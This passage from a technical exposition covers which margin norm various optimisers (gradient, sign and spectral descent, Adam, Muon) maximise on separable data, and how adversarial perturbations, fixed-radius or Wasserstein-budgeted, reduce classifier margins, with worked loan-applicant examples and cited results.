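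The same duality applies when the features form a matrix X and the score is the sum of the products of matching entries of W and X. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along certain perpendicular directions. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, and its dual, the nuclear norm, is the sum of them all. Spectral descent, which is steepest descent with the spectral norm on W, sets all the nonzero singular values of each update to 1. Muon, an optimiser for large language models, does the same to a running average of gradients. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) shows that both methods maximise the spectral-norm margin if they compute the singular values exactly. This margin corresponds to distance in feature space measured with the nuclear norm.

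With more than two classes, W has a row of weights for each class, and a point's margin is the score of its own class minus the highest other score. Dividing this margin by N(W) no longer gives the exact distance to the boundary, because the boundary between two classes depends only on the difference of their rows. The Euclidean length of that difference is at most √2 times the spectral norm of W, so the spectral margin divided by √2 is a lower bound on how far a correctly classified point must move to reach a boundary with another class.

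### Mini-batches and momentum

These theorems assume that every step uses the whole training set. In practice, each step uses a small sample, or mini-batch. Earlier proofs show that ordinary gradient descent still reaches the ℓ2 maximum-margin direction with mini-batches if the steps are small enough. Methods that normalise each update can fail, because a well-classified point then moves the weights as far as a poorly classified one.

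Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, give an example with two points. In binary form, they are (1, −0.5) with label +1 and (0.5, −1) with label −1. The weights (1, 1) separate them, and sign descent on both points together finds those weights immediately. On one point at a time, sign descent adds a multiple of (1, −1) for the first point and subtracts one for the second. The weights stay proportional to (1, −1), which gives both points the same score, so the classifier never gets both right.

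Momentum replaces each gradient with a running average, in which the previous average has weight β₁ and the new gradient has weight 1 − β₁. If β₁ is close enough to 1, the average covers many mini-batches and their differences largely cancel. Suppose the algorithm reshuffles the data into m mini-batches at each epoch and no feature vector has an ℓ1 length above R. With step sizes that decrease suitably, Li and colleagues guarantee a margin of at least

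γ* − 2(1 − β₁)m(m² − 1)R

in the limit, as long as this is positive. More momentum or larger mini-batches bring the guarantee closer to γ*.

The guarantee is conservative. Since γ* is at most 2R in the paper's setting, the guarantee requires β₁ to be above about 0.999 for ten mini-batches. In the paper's experiment, with 200 points in ten mini-batches and Euclidean steps, β₁ = 0.99 was enough to approach the maximum-margin solution. With β₁ = 0.5 the algorithm moved only part of the way toward that solution, and without momentum it did not converge to it.

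Li and colleagues also proved that variance reduction, which corrects each mini-batch gradient using a full gradient computed at the start of the epoch, restores the exact limit γ* for any batch size, though their bound on its speed is worse. With one point per step and neither remedy, the limit can be a different classifier. In a dataset where every point lies on its class's own axis, sign descent converged to a direction that depended on the number of points in each class and not on their distance from the origin, the reverse of a maximum-margin classifier.

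### Adam and Muon with a stability constant

Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, plus a small constant s that prevents division by zero. When the gradient changes slowly and is much larger than s, the ratio is close to +1 or −1 and Adam behaves like sign descent. On separable data the gradient goes to zero. Once it is far below s, the divisor is almost constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent. This is why Adam maximises ℓ1 distance in some proofs, where s = 0, and Euclidean distance in others, where s is positive.

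*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) works out when the change happens for full-batch Adam. With step sizes proportional to 1/√t, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps of order (ln(1/s))², which is about 340 for the common default s = 10⁻⁸. The classifier is still close to the sign-descent solution then, because its weights are already so large that later steps barely change their direction. If the gradient-descent solution is different, moving substantially towards it takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/s, and 1/s is 100 million here. With step sizes proportional to 1/t, the number of steps grows exponentially in a power of 1/s. So for small s, ℓ1 distance is the better description of all but extremely long runs.

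AdaGrad, a predecessor of Adam, divides each coordinate of the gradient by the square root of the sum of that coordinate's past squared values. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that this sum stays bounded on separable data, so early gradients keep affecting the updates. Because the limit direction therefore depends on the starting point and the step size, AdaGrad does not maximize the margin under any one fixed norm.

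Muon also has a stability constant, usually 10⁻⁷, and it only approximates the step that equalises the singular values. It divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm plus the constant, then applies a polynomial five times (Newton–Schulz iteration) to push the singular values towards 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that with a positive constant and any fixed number of iterations, Muon converges to the Frobenius maximum-margin direction, as gradient descent does. Their theorem covers full-batch training of binary linear classifiers with a small constant step size.

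This again happens because the gradient vanishes. Once the gradient is far smaller than the constant, the singular values entering the polynomial are all close to zero, and the polynomial multiplies them by nearly the same factor. Five iterations of the usual polynomial multiply tiny singular values by about 485, so the gradient has to shrink to well below 10⁻⁹ before the update becomes proportional to it. Like Adam's late change, this happens when training continues long after the loss is negligible.

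Removing the constant does not restore the spectral margin. Wu and colleagues trained on a single diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The ratio of the two diagonal weights should be 2 for the Frobenius solution and 1 for the spectral one. With no constant and five iterations of the usual polynomial, the ratio instead settles between 5/9 and 3/4. A gentler cubic polynomial recovers the spectral margin, even with a positive constant, if the number of iterations grows with the logarithm of the step count. By step 300,000, their schedule requires 63 iterations per update.

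### Neural networks

Many neural networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights θ by a positive number c multiplies the output f(x; θ) by c^L for some fixed L. In networks with linear or ReLU units and no offsets, L is the number of layers. For homogeneous networks, the margin is the smallest value of yf(x; θ/N(θ)) over the training points. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich et al., 2024) showed that under steepest descent with infinitesimal steps, a margin of this kind starts to increase once the network classifies every training point correctly. Any direction the weights converge to is a stationary point (a KKT point) of the margin problem, where no small change improves the margin to first order.

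The margin problem is convex for a linear classifier, so every stationary point is a global maximum, but it may not be convex for a network. One example is the network u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, which has L = 2, trained by gradient descent on the point (2, 1) with label +1. The margin is 1, the largest possible, when u₁ = v₁ and the other two weights are zero. It is only 1/2 when u₂ = v₂ and the first two weights are zero, but this is also a stationary point. If u₁ and v₁ both start at zero, gradient descent never changes them, because the derivative for each is proportional to the other, so the margin ends at 1/2.

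The example also shows that duality no longer connects N to a distance between feature vectors. Gradient descent uses the Euclidean norm on u and v, but the structure of the network changes the distance, so the best solution here ignores the second feature, as the ℓ∞-distance solution did in the table.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the stationary-point result to optimisers with momentum. Muon with exact singular values reaches a stationary point for the largest spectral norm of any layer, and Adam without a stability constant reaches one for the ℓ∞ norm of all the weights. The proofs assume that the direction of the weights converges, that the margin stays positive, and that the learning rate falls faster than t^(1/L − 1). They also require smooth activations, so they don't cover ReLU unless a further condition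 holds.

Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits, with 2,048 training images and ten random seeds. Normalised gradient descent produced the largest ℓ2 margin, Adam and sign descent with momentum the largest ℓ∞ margins, and Muon the largest spectral margin. ReLU networks showed the same pattern, even though the further condition appeared to fail for them.

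Later the same year, *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studied Adam with learning rates that fall more slowly. For a four-layer network, the ℓ∞ result holds if the rate falls faster than t^(−3/4). Between t^(−3/4) and t^(−1/4), it holds if the gradient's direction converges to a vector with no zero entries. If the rate falls more slowly than t^(−1/4), or stays constant, Adam has no fixed margin norm. In that case the gradient shrinks so fast that old gradients dominate the running average of squared gradients. The relative sizes of Adam's divisors then stop changing, and Adam becomes gradient descent with a separate fixed scale for each weight. It maximises a weighted ℓ2 margin, in the same stationary-point sense, but the scales depend on the training path, so two runs on the same data can approach different classifiers.

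### Margin norms and test error

Knowing which margin each optimiser maximises is not enough to predict which optimiser will make the fewest mistakes on new data. Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *From Geometry to Generalization*, compared Adam and Muon with row normalisation, which divides each class's row of the gradient by that row's length. Row normalisation maximises the margin relative to the longest row of the weight matrix W, so it stays close to Euclidean distance for each class.

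The best weights for a class point towards its average when there are many features and a comparable number of classes, the class averages are drawn from a normal distribution, and the noise is equally strong in every direction. Under these conditions, row normalisation finds that direction. Adam keeps only the signs of the average's coordinates, which turns the weights about 37 degrees away from it. Muon with exact singular values turns them about 21 degrees away when there are twice as many classes as features. Row normalisation therefore has the highest accuracy on new data, and in simulations it beat the others on all 30 random datasets.

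Adam can be more accurate than row normalisation if some features vary much more than others, both between class averages and within classes. The average is then no longer the best direction because it gives too much weight to noisy features, whereas Adam evens out the weights. Rotating all the data at random spreads the noise across the coordinates without making the problem harder or easier, and row normalisation is again more accurate. Kim and colleagues also trained only the last layer of a small language model, where row normalisation gave the best predictions on held-out text. Their proofs cover only linear classifiers, with Adam's stability constant set to zero.

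## What an adversary who moves each point does to the margin

If an adversary can move the points, the learner has a reason to measure the margin in the norm that limits those moves. Suppose an adversary knows w and b and may change each applicant's features by any move v with ||v|| ≤ ε, where ε is the attack radius. The adversary lowers the scores of borrowers who would repay and raises those of borrowers who would default. The limit ε applies to each applicant separately, so moving one applicant less does not let the adversary move another farther.

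### The worst-case score

A move v changes the functional margin y(w·x + b) by y w·v. By the dual-norm inequality this change is never below −ε||w||_*, and the move v = −yε v(w) reaches that value. The smallest functional margin the adversary can produce is therefore

y(w·x + b) − ε||w||_*.

Dividing by ||w||_* shows that the attack lowers every geometric margin by exactly ε. The worst move depends on the label and the weights but not on x, so the adversary can use one move for everyone who repaid and the opposite move for everyone who defaulted.

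Under the bank's original rule, with w = (3, 4) and b = −24, an ℓ∞ attack of radius 1 lowers every borrower's functional margin by 7, so the margins of the four past borrowers fall from 12, 10, 6 and 11 to 5, 3, −1 and 4. The defaulter at (2, 3) now appears at (3, 4), scores 1 and gets a loan. The maximum-margin line, savings + years = 7.5, has an ℓ∞ margin of 1.25, so it still classifies all four correctly under the same attack.

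A hyperplane still classifies every point correctly after the attack exactly when its smallest margin exceeds ε, so such a hyperplane exists only if γ* > ε. The attack reduces every hyperplane's margin by the same ε, so the best hyperplane before the attack is still the best one after it, with margin γ* − ε. The convex hulls give the same result. Replacing each point with a ball of radius ε extends both hulls by ε in every direction, so the distance between them falls by 2ε and the margin, which is half that distance, falls by ε.

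This link between margin and robustness holds for any norm, so a learner who knows the adversary's norm doesn't need to know ε. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, credit the link to earlier work on robust optimisation by Ben-Tal and colleagues.

### Attacks in another norm

The learner may maximize the margin in a different norm from the one that limits the adversary. For the points (2, 1) with label +1 and (0, 0) with label −1, the line with the largest Euclidean margin is 2x₁ + x₂ = 2.5. Its ℓ∞ distance from each point is 2.5/3 = 5/6, whereas the line x₁ = 1 is at ℓ∞ distance 1 from each. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.9 can move the positive point to (1.1, 0.1), where 2x₁ + x₂ is 2.3, and the negative point to (0.9, 0.9), where it is 2.7. Both points are then on the wrong side of the Euclidean line but still on the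 right side of x₁ = 1.

With many features the difference can be much larger. Suppose the positive point has one strong feature equal to 10 and 100 weak features equal to 1, and the negative point has the opposite values. The best classifier for ℓ∞ distance uses only the strong feature and withstands any attack below 10. The Euclidean classifier's weights are proportional to the positive point's features. If they equal those features, the point's score is 200 and the weights' ℓ1 norm is 110, so an attack of 200/110, about 1.8, reaches the boundary. The first classifier withstands attacks 5.5 times as large. With a strong feature of 100 and 10,000 weak ones, the ratio is 50.5.

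The ratio in this example grows like √d/2, and it is at most √d for any dataset. The ℓ∞ length of a move never exceeds its ℓ2 length, so the largest ℓ∞ margin is at most the largest ℓ2 margin. The ℓ∞ margin of the ℓ2-optimal hyperplane equals its ℓ2 margin times ||w||₂/||w||₁, and this factor is at least 1/√d.

The same factor determines which attack radii are comparable across different numbers of features. For d features of typical size 1, *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) makes the attack radius proportional to d^(1/2 − 1/q), where ℓq is the dual of the attack norm. This radius is constant for ℓ2 attacks and shrinks as 1/√d for ℓ∞ attacks. If the ℓ∞ radius stayed fixed as d grew, the attack would eventually defeat any classifier that spread its weight over many features.

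A learner can match the norms by choosing the right optimiser. For ℓ∞ attacks that is coordinate descent, and the learner doesn't need to simulate an adversary. Faghri and colleagues draw this conclusion and show that the architecture matters too. Linear convolutional networks, which apply sliding filters but still compute a linear score, resist attacks whose size is measured by the largest Fourier coefficient of the move. These guarantees describe the limit of training, which ordinary training approaches slowly.

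### The adversarial hinge loss

The other way is to put the attack into the loss. The hinge loss rises as the functional margin falls, so its worst value over all the adversary's moves comes from the worst-case score:

max{0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε||w||_*}.

This function of w and b is convex because the score is linear, every norm is convex, and the larger of zero and a convex function is convex. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove the same for Euclidean attacks when the loss is any increasing convex function of −y w·x, such as the logistic loss. *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (2026) gives each point its own radius and adds half the squared length of w, which makes the best weights unique.

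The new term resembles the penalty on ||w||_* in the soft-margin machine, but it applies only to points with a positive loss. If all n points have a positive loss, the total contains nε||w||_*, as in a soft-margin machine with C = 1/(nε). If γ* > ε, some weights bring the total to zero, and the smallest such weights have dual norm 1/(γ* − ε). For the two points under ℓ∞ distance, w = (1, 0) suffices without an attack, but an attack of 0.9 requires w = (10, 0). When ε exceeds γ*, the only optimal weights for these two points are w = 0, which do not separate them.

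With larger datasets, the minimum for ε above γ* is a compromise. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) describes this minimum for the exponential loss. When ε is below γ*, no finite w minimises the loss, as in ordinary training. When ε is above γ*, there is exactly one minimiser, and it also minimises the loss on unattacked data plus some multiple of ||w||_*. Faghri and colleagues show that as ε grows without limit, the solution predicts the more common label for every point.

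Adding records never increases γ*, so a dataset that is separable under a given attack may stop being separable as it grows. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) treats the robustly separable and non-separable cases as two regimes, and the size of the training set determines which one applies.

One classifier can have a lower adversarial loss than another and still make more errors under attack. Suppose the first classifier gets every attacked point right, but only just, so each hinge loss is slightly below 1. The second gets nine in ten slightly wrong and the tenth comfortably right, so its average loss is lower, at about 0.9. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves that the only losses that always rank classifiers by their error under attack are positive multiples of the 0/1 loss, plus a constant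 for each label. The proof compares arbitrary classifiers, so reversals as severe as the ones it uses may be rarer among linear classifiers.

### How fast adversarial training reaches a large margin

Adversarial training alternates between moving each training point in the worst allowed way for the current weights and taking a gradient step as if the moved points were the data. For a linear classifier, the worst move has a formula, and the gradient step is a descent step on the convex worst-case loss.

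Charles and colleagues begin with an adversarial perceptron for Euclidean attacks, in which every feature vector has length at most 1 and there is no offset. It changes the weights whenever the attack could make a point wrong, that is, whenever y w·x ≤ ε||w||. The change adds yx − εw/||w||, which is y times the attacked point. Novikoff's argument carries over. Each change now adds at least γ* − ε to the component of w along the best direction, and at most (1 + ε)² to the squared length of w. The perceptron therefore stops after at most

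((1 + ε)/(γ* − ε))²

changes, with every margin above ε. The table assumes γ* = 0.5.

| Attack radius ε | Share of γ* guaranteed | Largest number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.40 | 80% | 196 |
| 0.45 | 90% | 841 |
| 0.49 | 98% | 22,201 |

As ε approaches γ*, the guaranteed margin approaches the largest possible, but the bound on the number of changes grows without limit. For logistic regression with a fixed step size, Charles and colleagues bound the number of gradient steps needed for a margin of ε by slightly more than order 1/(γ* − ε)². The largest step size they allow also shrinks in proportion to γ* − ε, so in practice the bound grows more like 1/(γ* − ε)³.

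An attack can speed up training. In an example like those Charles and colleagues use, the only training point is (1, 0) with label +1, and gradient descent on the logistic loss starts from bad weights, (0, 10), and takes steps of size 1. Ordinary training never changes the second weight, because the point's second feature is zero. The margin therefore grows only as the first weight grows, and it takes about 930 million steps to reach 0.9. With an attack of radius 0.9, each step also shrinks the second weight, and training reaches the same margin in 13 steps.

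This speed depends on the gradient steps. Charles and colleagues also consider a learner that keeps every attacked point it has seen and, in each round, picks any hyperplane that separates them all. In the worst case, the number of rounds for which its margin stays small grows exponentially with the number of features, because high-dimensional space contains exponentially many poor directions that differ substantially from one another, and each round may rule out only a few.

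Li and colleagues explain how the choice of ε affects the final direction. Under Euclidean attacks smaller than γ*, the part of w perpendicular to the best direction stays bounded, provided the support vectors span the whole feature space. The length of w grows at least like

ln(t(γ* − ε)²)/(γ* − ε),

leaving out smaller factors. A small γ* − ε makes w longer, so the perpendicular part matters less. But the logarithm is negative until t exceeds about 1/(γ* − ε)², so too small a gap delays any guarantee. For a run of T steps, Li and colleagues set γ* − ε in proportion to √(ln T/T). The error in direction, measured as one minus the cosine of the angle, is then of order ln T/√T, compared with 1/ln T for ordinary training.

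This schedule requires knowing γ*, which the learner is trying to find. If the learner overestimates γ* and sets ε above it, no hyperplane classifies every attacked point correctly. A cautious learner would start with a small ε and raise it after each success, since reaching a margin of ε proves that γ* is at least ε.

### Gradient descent under non-Euclidean attacks

When the attack and the optimiser use different norms, both influence the limit. Li and colleagues show that gradient descent under an attack smaller than γ* approaches the direction that maximises the smallest value of

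(y w·x − ε||w||_*)/||w||₂.

This is the Euclidean maximum-margin classifier for the data with each point replaced by a ball around it in the attack norm. It classifies every attacked point correctly, but its margin in the attack norm is generally below γ*.

If the only training point is (2, 1) with label +1, an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε can move it anywhere in a square whose nearest corner to the origin is (2 − ε, 1 − ε). For ε below 1, the weights point toward that corner, so they are proportional to (2, 1) with no attack and to (3, 1) at ε = 0.5. From ε = 1 onwards, the attack can cancel the second feature, and the weights become (1, 0). The ℓ∞ distance from the original point to the boundary rises from 1.67 with no attack to 1.75 at ε = 0.5 and reaches its maximum of 2 at ε = 1.

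*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to steepest descent in any ℓr norm N with infinitesimal steps. The limit minimises N(w) + λ||w||_* among weights whose functional margins on the original data are all at least 1, and λ grows with ε. At the largest radius the data can withstand, every choice of N gives a classifier with the largest margin in the attack norm, so the optimiser no longer matters. It matters most at intermediate radii, where the attack is a real threat but there are still many classifiers to choose from.

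Training can take a long time to approach these limits. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*, speed it up by dividing each step size by the current loss, which keeps the steps from shrinking as the loss does. For ℓs attacks with 1 < s ≤ 2 and a sufficiently small radius, the robust margin is then within order (ln n)/T of its maximum after T steps. Adding Nesterov-style acceleration, a form of momentum, improves this to (ln n)/T² and gives a rate of (ln n)/T for finite s above 2. These rates match the best ones Wang and colleagues report for unattacked data.

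The analysis does not cover ℓ∞ attacks, the kind most common in practice. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove that gradient descent under ℓ∞ attacks converges to the mixed-norm direction for any constant step size, whereas Li and colleagues' proof required steps exponentially small in √d. The error in direction shrinks like (ln ln t)/ln t, and Feng and Paudice give a two-point dataset with two features on which it shrinks no faster.

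They also found that larger steps can guarantee a quick fall in the loss in ordinary logistic regression, but not in adversarial training. For every number of steps T above 64/ε, with ε below 2, some dataset keeps the adversarial loss above a fixed positive constant at step T, whatever the step size. This dataset is a single point with a first feature of 2 and a huge number of features far smaller than ε. Gradient descent keeps pushing the weights on the tiny features back and forth across zero, and together these weights reduce the margin under attack by more than the first feature increases it. The construction needs 16T⁴ tiny features, about 286 million for ε = 1 and the smallest T allowed, so it is weak evidence about datasets of ordinary size.

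### Robust error on new data

A classifier's robust error is the probability that an allowed move makes it misclassify a new point. Bounds on robust error contain an extra complexity term due to the attack. If the weights have ℓr norm at most W and the dual of the attack norm is ℓq, Tsilivis and colleagues give this term as at most

εW/(2√n) × max{d^(1/q − 1/r), 1}.

For ℓ∞ attacks, q = 1. The last factor is 1 if we limit the ℓ1 norm of the weights and √d if we limit their ℓ2 norm, but W also depends on the norm. Suppose there are 512 features and the true classifier gives a weight of 1 to four of them and 0 to the rest. Its ℓ1 norm is 4, while its ℓ2 norm is 2, which becomes about 45 when multiplied by √512. If the true classifier gives every feature a weight of 1, the ℓ1 norm and the ℓ2 norm multiplied by √512 are both 512. The √d penalty therefore matters when few features are relevant.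 When the true weights are dense and each data point has few nonzero features, the full bound favours ℓ2 even under ℓ∞ attacks.

Tsilivis and colleagues compared coordinate descent, which favours a small ℓ1 norm, with gradient descent on simulated data. When both the true weights and the data were dense, the two methods had similar gaps between training and test accuracy without attacks. Under ℓ∞ attacks with few training points, coordinate descent's gap was more than 20 percentage points smaller, although the bounds had suggested similar performance. Gradient descent did about as well as coordinate descent when each weight was written as a difference of two squares, which changes the implicit norm but not the set of possible classifiers.

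An explicit penalty on the weights requires the same choice. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) calculates test errors exactly in the limit where the numbers of features and records grow together. It finds that as ε grows, the choice of penalty matters more and the best penalty shifts smoothly from ℓ2 to ℓ1, often the dual of the attack norm. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, use the same kind of limit for data with several types of feature. They find that defending the features vulnerable to attack is beneficial, and that uniform protection is an effective defence.

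Maximising the robust margin on the training data may not give the lowest robust error. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, simulated 1,000 training points with 8,000 normally distributed features, where the sign of the first feature alone determined the label. They trained logistic regression under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.1. The classifier with the largest robust Euclidean margin had higher robust and ordinary error than one trained with a penalty on the squared length of w. Stopping gradient descent early also gave lower errors than training to convergence.

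The true classifier's margin on such data is the smallest absolute value of the first feature, which is typically about 0.001 among 1,000 points. A classifier that uses all 8,000 features can reach a Euclidean margin above 1.8, because the many irrelevant features let it keep every training point far from the boundary. Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that a strong penalty helps because it makes training favour a large average margin over a large minimum margin, which allows sparser weights. This resembles the boosting experiments, where raising the minimum margin lowered most of the others. Flipping some training labels at random even reduced the robust error of unpenalised training, because the data were no longer robustly separable, but training with the best penalty still had a lower robust error.

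About 8% of points lie within 0.1 of the true boundary, so an attack can add noise by carrying them across it while they keep their old labels. The penalty still helped when Donhauser and colleagues repeated the experiment using only moves that leave the first feature unchanged, which avoid this noise. The mismatch between the Euclidean margin and the ℓ∞ attacks may explain part of the result, but they found the same benefit in linear regression with Euclidean attacks and a Euclidean penalty. There, the penalty reduces the weight on irrelevant directions faster than it distorts the relevant one, and errors in the irrelevant directions matter more under attack.

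For nonlinear classifiers, the best optimiser is harder to predict. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 2s from 7s under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.2. Networks trained with sign descent and with gradient descent both classified every attacked training image correctly, but sign descent gave about four percentage points higher accuracy on attacked test images. With convolutional networks on all ten digits, gradient descent did better. Even a kernel machine, which is linear in its transformed features, has no simple formula for the worst move in the original features. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes adversarial training for such machines as an open problem and offers an approximation for small ε.

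## What a perturbation budget shared across the data does to the margin

A fixed attack radius lets the adversary move every applicant up to the same distance, including those too far from the boundary to cross it. With a shared budget, the adversary may move some applicants a long way and leave others alone, as long as the average distance moved is at most β. A fraudster with a limited sum to spend on forged documents faces this kind of limit.

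The same perturbation budget can cause many more errors when it limits the average perturbation across the data instead of the perturbation of each point. The line savings + years = 7.5 has Euclidean margins of 1.77, 1.77, 1.77 and 2.47 on the four past borrowers, so an adversary who can move each point by at most 0.5 causes no errors. If 0.5 limits only the average move, the adversary can make the line wrong on 28% of applicants.

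### The Wasserstein ball

Each of the n records stands for a share 1/n of all applicants. A transport plan lists how large a share moves from each point to each destination. Multiplying each share by the distance it moves and adding the results gives the average distance moved over the whole population. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest such average among all plans that turn one into the other, and the Wasserstein ball of radius β contains every distribution within β of the data. Labels stay fixed because changing one counts as moving an infinite distance.

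A plan can split a record, for example by moving a tenth of the applicants who resemble one borrower and leaving the rest in place. The ball also includes every attack of fixed radius β, because if nobody moves further than β, the average distance is at most β. The worst-case error under a shared budget of β is therefore at least as high as under a fixed radius of β.

### The cheapest errors

Turning a share v of applicants at distance d from misclassification into errors uses vd of the budget. To cause as many errors as possible, an adversary should therefore start with the applicants closest to the boundary and work outwards until the budget runs out. Applicants whom the classifier already gets wrong use none of the budget. Ho-Nguyen and Wright identify this as a fractional knapsack problem, which is solved by filling a bag in order of value per unit of weight, taking part of an item if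 the whole doesn't fit.

Under the bank's original rule, the four borrowers have Euclidean margins of 1.2, 2, 2.2 and 2.4, and each represents a quarter of applicants. With a budget of β = 0.5, the adversary uses 0.3 to move the whole quarter at distance 1.2 across the line. The remaining 0.2 moves another 10% of all applicants across from distance 2, so the worst-case error is 35%. With the maximum-margin line, the nearest borrowers are at distance 1.77, so the worst-case error is 0.5/1.77, or 28%.

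### Fewest errors first, then the largest margin

If no hyperplane separates the data, every hyperplane misclassifies some point, so the smallest distance to misclassification is always zero and cannot be used to rank hyperplanes. Ho-Nguyen and Wright extend the maximum margin to such data. Let ρ* be the smallest share of the data that any hyperplane misclassifies. For each hyperplane that misclassifies only this share, they consider the smallest distance to misclassification among the correctly classified points. The generalised margin γ* is the largest of these distances. For separable data, ρ* is zero and γ* is the ordinary maximum margin.

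In the earlier inseparable example, the borrowers at (1, 1) and (3, 3) repaid and those at (1, 3) and (3, 1) defaulted. Every line misclassifies at least one of them, so ρ* is 1/4. The line savings + years = 5 misclassifies (1, 1) and classifies the other three correctly, each at a Euclidean distance of 0.71, the largest margin possible. Misclassifying any other borrower instead allows the same margin, so four lines tie. On these data the soft-margin machine returned w = 0.

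Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that a small enough shared budget selects exactly this kind of classifier. Let ρ̄ be the smallest share above ρ* that any set of data points adds up to. If β is positive and

β < (ρ̄ − ρ*)γ*,

the lowest worst-case error that any hyperplane can achieve is

ρ* + β/γ*,

and the hyperplanes that achieve it are those with error ρ* and margin γ*.

The greedy argument explains why. A hyperplane with error ρ* and margin η has error ρ* before the adversary moves anything. Using the budget β on the closest correctly classified point adds β/η, provided β is too small to move that point's whole share. The total, ρ* + β/η, decreases as η grows. A hyperplane that starts with more errors already has an error of at least ρ̄, which exceeds ρ* + β/γ*. A hyperplane with error ρ* but a very small margin does no better, because the budget is enough to move a whole point.

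For example, if four equally likely points are separable with γ* = 0.5, then ρ* = 0 and ρ̄ = 0.25, so the threshold for β is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A budget of β = 0.05 is below this threshold, and the worst-case error of the maximum-margin classifier is 0.05/0.5 = 0.10. The adversary achieves this by moving two fifths of the applicants at one of the closest points. A separating hyperplane with a margin of 0.4 would have a worst-case error of 0.125, and a hyperplane that misclassified a point would have a worst-case error of at least 0.25, however far the other points were from it.

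The result also covers approximate solutions. If a learner in this example stops at a separating hyperplane with a worst-case error of 0.11, the hyperplane's margin must be at least 0.05/0.11, or about 0.45. If the attack instead has a fixed radius below γ*, every hyperplane with a margin above that radius has zero error, so minimising the error does not single out the largest margin.

For n equally likely records, the threshold is γ*/n. If β is below this threshold, the total distance available across all the records is less than γ*, so the adversary cannot move even one record across the maximum-margin boundary. With 10,000 records and γ* = 0.5, the guarantee covers only β below 0.00005.

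Budgets chosen for statistical reasons are usually much larger. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) cites a result that, with n records, radii of order 1/√n are asymptotically optimal for protecting against sampling error. For 10,000 records, that is of order 0.01. A ball large enough to contain the true distribution may need a radius of order n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of features. When d is large, this radius hardly shrinks as n grows.

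### Larger budgets and the average of the smallest margins

Above the threshold, the relevant quantity is the conditional value-at-risk of the margin. At level ρ, this is the average distance to misclassification among the fraction ρ of applicants with the smallest distances. The term comes from finance, where it refers to the average of an investment's worst outcomes.

Making the closest share ρ wrong costs ρ times their average distance. The worst-case error is therefore at most ρ exactly when

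ρ × (conditional value-at-risk at level ρ) ≥ β.

The classifier with the lowest worst-case error therefore also has the largest conditional value-at-risk at the level equal to that error. The learner chooses β, which determines how many of the smallest margins count.

The clerk's mislabelled record at (5, 4) moved the maximum-margin line from 7.5 to 9.5 and cut the margin from 1.77 to 0.35. Each record now stands for a fifth of applicants, so the threshold is 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07. The table gives the worst-case error of both lines.

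| β | savings + years = 9.5 | savings + years = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14.1% | 22.8% |
| 0.10 | 28.3% | 25.7% |
| 0.20 | 56.6% | 31.3% |

At β = 0.05, the line at 9.5, which fits the clerk's error, is better. At β = 0.10, the line at 7.5 is better. It does not fit the bad record, but the other four are much further from the boundary. The average distance for the closest 25.7% of applicants is 0.39 under the line at 7.5, counting the bad record as zero, and 0.35 under the line at 9.5.

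The maximum-margin classifier can also remain optimal above the threshold. For the original four borrowers, the threshold is 0.44, but the line at 7.5 stays optimal until β reaches 0.88, where its worst-case error is one half. Beyond that, a rule with w = 0 that approves everyone is better. It misclassifies every defaulter, but its error stays at one half because changing the features cannot change its decisions.

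Real populations may have applicants arbitrarily close to the boundary, so the margin is zero and β/γ* is undefined. Suppose that, just on the correct side of the boundary, each unit of distance contains a share g of the population. Moving everyone within a small distance s across the boundary adds gs to the error and uses gs²/2 of the budget, so a small budget β adds about √(2βg) to the error. With g = 0.2 and β = 0.001, that is two percentage points. A hyperplane through a sparsely populated region has a smaller g, so the same budget adds less error. *Non-Convex Robust Hypothesis Testing using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets* (2024) interprets this density term as a penalty on small margins.

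### From the worst case to the ramp loss

To find the best hyperplane, a learner needs the worst-case error in a form that an algorithm can minimise. Put a price t > 0 on each unit of distance. An applicant at distance d whom the adversary turns into an error counts as 1, which we can write as (1 − td) + td. Over everyone who becomes an error, the td terms add up to at most tβ, and the 1 − td terms to at most the population average of max{0, 1 − td}. The worst-case error is therefore at most

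βt + the average of max{0, 1 − td}.

Linear-programming duality shows that the bound is exact at the best price.

Because rescaling w and b leaves the classifier unchanged, the learner can scale them so that ||w||_* equals t. Then td equals max{0, m}, where m is the functional margin y(w·x + b). Choosing the price and the hyperplane together becomes

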